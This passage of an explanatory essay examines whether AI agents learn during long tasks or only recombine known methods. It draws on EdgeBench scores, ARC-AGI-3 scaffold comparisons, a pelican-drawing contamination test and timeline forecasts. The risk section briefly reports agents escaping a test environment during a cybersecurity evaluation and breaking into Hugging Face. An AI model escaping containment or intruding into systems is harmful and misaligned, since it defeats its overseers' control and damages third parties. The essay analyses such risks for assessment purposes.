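| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far follows a simple curve very closely:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time the model needs to reach half of it, and β sets how steep the curve is. With a ceiling of 60, a t_mid of one hour and a β of 1, the score is 30 after one hour, 40 after two, 48 after four and 53 after eight, with each doubling adding less than the one before.

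The best score of an agent that only gets lucky now and then also rises quickly and then flattens, so the close fit doesn't show that the agents learned. Zhu and colleagues therefore compared two ways of spending 12 hours on 17 of the tasks. In one, Opus 4.8 worked continuously. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, starting from scratch each time, and only its best result counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points and the restarts 36.1.

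This rules out luck as the whole explanation, but the gap of 6.9 points may overstate the learning. A restarted agent loses its half-finished program as well as everything it has found out, and losing the program could lower its score even if it remembered everything. A better comparison would add an agent that keeps the program but loses its notes and history, and another that keeps the notes but has to write the program again.

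Another EdgeBench result comes closer to separating the two. On 42 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with a million-token context window than with a 200,000-token one after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after twelve. The model could save files in both setups, so the difference presumably came from how much of its own history it could still read.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to account for what the models already knew. They chose 18 tasks on which different models scored about the same on their first attempt, around 7 points, and measured how much each gained in two hours. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. Newer models also improved their score with a larger share of their submissions. But models with the same first score may still differ in what they know. If one knows a single method for a problem and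 another knows five, their first attempts may score the same, and the second model will then improve as it tries its other methods.

A run by GPT-5.5 shows how hard it is to tell learning from recombination. The agent had to recreate the analysis in the paper on the first detection of gravitational waves, without internet access. The paper is so well known that the model had almost certainly read about it, yet its first score was only 42.8. It made 224 submissions, 27 of which clearly improved on its previous best, and finished with 67.0 overall. When the judge's feedback showed that its estimates of the black holes' speed and separation were the weakest part, it worked on them for an hour and raised that part of the score from 64 to 89. The techniques it tried may all have been familiar, but it needed the feedback to find out which of them to use and where.

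EdgeBench compares agents only with one another. RE-Bench, METR's 2024 set of machine learning research problems, compared agents with human experts, and the experts' scores rose more with extra hours than the agents' did. That fits the view that people learn during a long task and that the agents of the time mostly didn't. But people also start slowly on unfamiliar tasks, which leaves their scores more room to rise. The agents tested are also two years out of date.

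A commenter on METR's early results suggested a finer measure, based on steps that recur within a task. A person who fails at such a step often gets it right almost every time after some practice. The commenter expected a model with fixed weights to keep failing at about the same rate, and thought this explained why its chances of success fall so sharply on longer tasks while people often eventually succeed. Researchers could check this by plotting an agent's recorded success at each recurring step against the number of earlier tries. They would have to make sure that the later occasions weren't simply easier.

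### Games without instructions

Another way to limit the role of prior knowledge is to put agents somewhere unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced 135 simple video games for this purpose. Their design is based on the definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, which comes from Chollet, a co-founder of the foundation. A game shows a grid of up to 16 colours and accepts a few key presses and clicks. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The games use only what Chollet thinks people are born knowing, plus ideas such as gravity, and they avoid letters, numbers and cultural symbols. According to *Schema* (2026), later levels recombine the rules players discovered in earlier ones.

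The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the player used:

level score = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

Here a is the agent's number of actions, and h is roughly the median number for people who completed the level on their first try. *VISTA* (2026) gives this version of the formula from the official scoring program, though the foundation's paper applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people do scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Thinking doesn't count as an action, so the score measures how much experience an agent needs rather than how much computation.

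Level 5 counts five times as much as level 1, so the score favours agents that carry what they learn from one level to the next. Suppose people need 20 actions for each of five levels. One agent uses 80, 60, 20, 20 and 20 actions, while another uses 40 on each level. Both take 200 actions, but the first scores 82% and the second only 25%.

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol later reached 7.8%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports a score of 99.9% for Astra, which many news stories compared with Sol's 7.8%. But the 99.9% came from a different scaffold, so the fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%. TNW acknowledges making this mistake in its own coverage in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

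In the standard scaffold, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other scaffold, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's private reasoning from one action to the next, in a form that outsiders can't read, and condenses the history when it gets long. ARC Prize ran Astra in both at several levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Provider Adapter |
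|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns used the same weights and games. Astra did far better in the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than in the standard scaffold at maximum effort. Its ability to retain earlier work affected its performance much more than the amount of reasoning before each move.

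OpenAI had found the same effect in July and reported it in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It could still read its past moves and brief notes, but the scaffold dropped the oldest of these once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead of cutting it off, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

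The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's answer that official scores need one standard set-up so that people can compare models fairly. That is reasonable for ranking models, but the score with an agent's memory intact better shows what it can do in practice.

Astra worked out one unfamiliar game after another, and in the Provider Adapter it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It makes more sense to say that the model and its record learned the games together, and that neither could have done so alone, than to say that Astra learned nothing because its weights didn't change. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, whom OpenAI quotes in *GPT-6 Astra*, praises how efficiently the model "learns" to solve new environments.

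Human performance on these games is also imperfect. When ARC Prize says people can solve all of them, it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. ARC Prize nevertheless expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after the systems learned to finish the games, but Astra's results disproved this within six months.

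Byrnes could accept all of this. A player has to discover which object it controls and what opens a door, but the games were designed to require only ideas that a well-read model already has. In his terms, Astra collected information but didn't build new knowledge. Its notes make this a little less clear-cut. Astra invented its own shorthand for each game. In one, "retract10 to2" was a step in a plan for moving the game's coloured mechanisms. The shorthand made later descriptions shorter, which is one sign of a new concept, although moving parts and lengths are familiar ideas. A high score is much stronger evidence against the view that models with fixed weights can't adapt to new surroundings at all than it is against Byrnes's view.

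Low scores are harder to interpret, because an agent may fail for reasons unrelated to learning. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of one game, presented in several forms. When the model got the picture as a grid of numbers, it used 200 to 300 actions and still failed. It completed the level in 12 to 24 actions with an ordinary image, and in 6 when it also got a description of the scene and could run code. People need about 10. Banwait concludes that the main obstacle was seeing the game rather than planning, but ran each condition only once.

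The foundation's paper disagrees about perception. It argues that Opus 4.6 could make sense of the grids, because a hand-built scaffold raised its score from 0% to 97% on one game. On another game, the same scaffold left it at 0%. Whichever explanation is right, changing the presentation or scaffold sometimes turned failure into success without any change to the model's weights. For this reason, Zhu and colleagues excluded tasks that depend mainly on vision from EdgeBench.

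### Comparing a combination with its parts

Willison asked talkie to draw a pelican on a bicycle, a test he has given to new language models for years. The test became so famous that people suspected AI companies of training for it. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) answered that companies that did this would get caught, because their models would draw other animals on other vehicles noticeably worse.

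Castillo, in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, tested this in July 2026. He combined eight animals with six vehicles, which gives 48 requests, and put each request to seven models three times. That produced 1,008 pictures, which other language models scored. If a model has practised the famous picture, that picture should be better than one would expect from the model's other pelicans and other bicycles. A simple way to calculate the expected score is

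expected = pelican average + bicycle average − overall average

Suppose a model's pictures score 5 out of 10 on average, with pictures of pelicans scoring 5.5 and pictures of bicycles 4.5. Its pictures of pelicans on bicycles should then score about 5. If they score 8, the model has probably been trained on them specifically.

According to Willison's (2026) summary, no model drew the famous pair better than expected from the pair's separate parts. GLM-5.2 came closest, but the effect was small enough to be due to chance. With three pictures per combination, the test could easily miss a modest advantage. If scores for the same request typically vary by 1.5 points, the average of three is uncertain by about 0.9 points.

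The grid also wouldn't detect general training in drawing with code, because that would improve every picture in it. Another reader wondered whether the companies train their models this way. It would be odd to call this cheating, since the model would have learned a skill rather than the answer to one question. But its success on a new combination, such as a heron on a scooter, would then be weak evidence that it can learn to draw something unfamiliar.

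With a small change, the same design could test for learning during a task. The wholesaler's query language has several keywords and several kinds of report. An experimenter could test an agent on every combination of keyword and report, let it practise a few with feedback, and then retest it on all of them. If it improved only on the combinations it had practised, it probably copied its earlier queries. If it improved on every kind of report that uses "known", including kinds it hadn't practised, it learned something about the keyword. The agent would have to start each retest with the same notes, so that one test didn't serve as practice for the next.

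### Using a time horizon somewhere else

A time horizon is measured on a particular set of tasks, and METR's tasks mostly require skills that many people have written about. In 2025 one sceptic predicted that models would pass METR's eight-hour tests by early 2027, but that such a model, put in an engineer's job with the information on the engineer's computer, still couldn't reliably do a day's work. The first half came true early, and OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks give the second half some support.

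A company with a large private codebase can test how well a horizon applies to its own work. It could give 20 issues that its engineers have already fixed, in order, to one agent that keeps its notes, and also give each issue to a fresh copy of the agent. If the fresh copies do well, the codebase is ordinary enough for the horizon to be a fair guide. If they do badly while the agent with notes keeps improving, the horizon overstates what an agent can do on its first day there and may understate what it can do by its second month. If neither does well, the company shouldn't rely on the horizon at all. The agents must not have access to the old fixes, and a few runs with the issues in a different order would show whether the later ones were just easier.

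A new scientific field has no old issues to test an agent on, so the nearest substitute is a holdout experiment. A time horizon measured on software is weak evidence of whether an agent would succeed or fail in such a field. The agent could fail because it lacks the concepts, or succeed because the field needs fewer new ones than people expected.

Checks for contamination, meaning test material in a model's training data, can show that a model hasn't seen the answers, but not that the methods are new to it. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks models had already learned the methods for its two earlier benchmarks, which used static puzzles on coloured grids. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning. The model then needs to adapt very little to solve a private puzzle it has never seen.

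The ARC Prize Foundation cites a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which correctly matched green to 3 and magenta to 6, the numbers ARC uses for those colours. The prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor its colours. This strongly suggests that the model had trained on ARC puzzles, but doesn't show how many. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation deliberately made the private games different from the public ones. This makes preparation harder, but a developer could still train a model on huge numbers of games invented for training.

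A capability that comes from training on similar tasks is still real, and a customer who needs an invoice program doesn't care whether the model was trained on many like it. The distinction matters when someone uses the result to predict how the model will handle a problem unlike any it was trained on.

### Forecasts

Much of the disagreement about AI timelines is about how often research needs new concepts. In their 2025 exchange, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that AI systems would outperform human programmers by mid-2028, while Wyeth expected no such systems before 2030. If progress in AI research comes mainly from better combinations of known methods, then longer time horizons lead fairly directly to automated research, and Kokotajlo is right to watch them closely. But horizons could keep doubling without bringing automated research much closer if progress regularly needs new ideas.

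An agent that only recombines known methods should gain most in its first hours on a research problem, then level off as it runs out of things to try. One that builds up new concepts should keep improving, and what it learned on one problem should help with the next. The EdgeBench curves flatten, which fits the first pattern, but the tasks have maximum scores, so the curve of any agent, including a human expert, would flatten eventually. Longer runs on open-ended problems would be more informative, especially if the agents carried their notes from one problem to another.

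Memory could also make progress less smooth than a trend line suggests. After METR's early results, one commenter expected horizons to grow faster once developers gave agents better memory. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, with no new training. Extrapolating from the official scores would not have predicted this increase, because the model already had the ability but the scaffold was discarding what it needed to use that ability.

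### Whether the distinction matters for risk

Whether an agent learns or only recombines what it knows may not matter for safety. An agent that breaks into a hospital's computers does the same damage whether it learned the method that morning or put it together from its training data. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Willison quotes the security expert Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an openly available model from 2025 could have done this kind of thing with the right tools. If he is right, the break-in required no new concepts.

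Even the defender of the template view thinks humanity might not survive models whose templates covered a year of human work.

The objection is right that known methods can cause a lot of harm, so a model isn't safe just because it "only" recombines them. But the distinction between learning and recombining helps people who assess risks predict where and when a model will be dangerous. An agent that relies on published techniques is most dangerous to systems that resemble ones people have written about. An unusual private system has some protection against such an agent, but much less against one that can spend a week inside the system learning how it works. For weapons, restricting a few crucial publications may help if a model can only combine published knowledge, but a model that can work out the missing parts from experiments would require other safeguards.

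Learning also means that a short safety test can understate what a model could do with more time. Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 on EdgeBench after two hours and 51.3 after twelve, so a two-hour test would have understated its twelve-hour score by about a quarter. An assessor who wants to know the most harm a model could do should let it run for as long as a real attacker would and let it keep its reasoning and notes.

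Where the learning is stored also determines how to remove it. If an agent has learned its way around a network it shouldn't have entered, its operator can delete the notes, files and hidden reasoning state, and the next session will start without them. The operator can read the notes first to see what the agent found out, but can't read the hidden state. If the developer has already trained the model on those records, deleting them is not enough, because every copy of the new version may have the knowledge in its weights.
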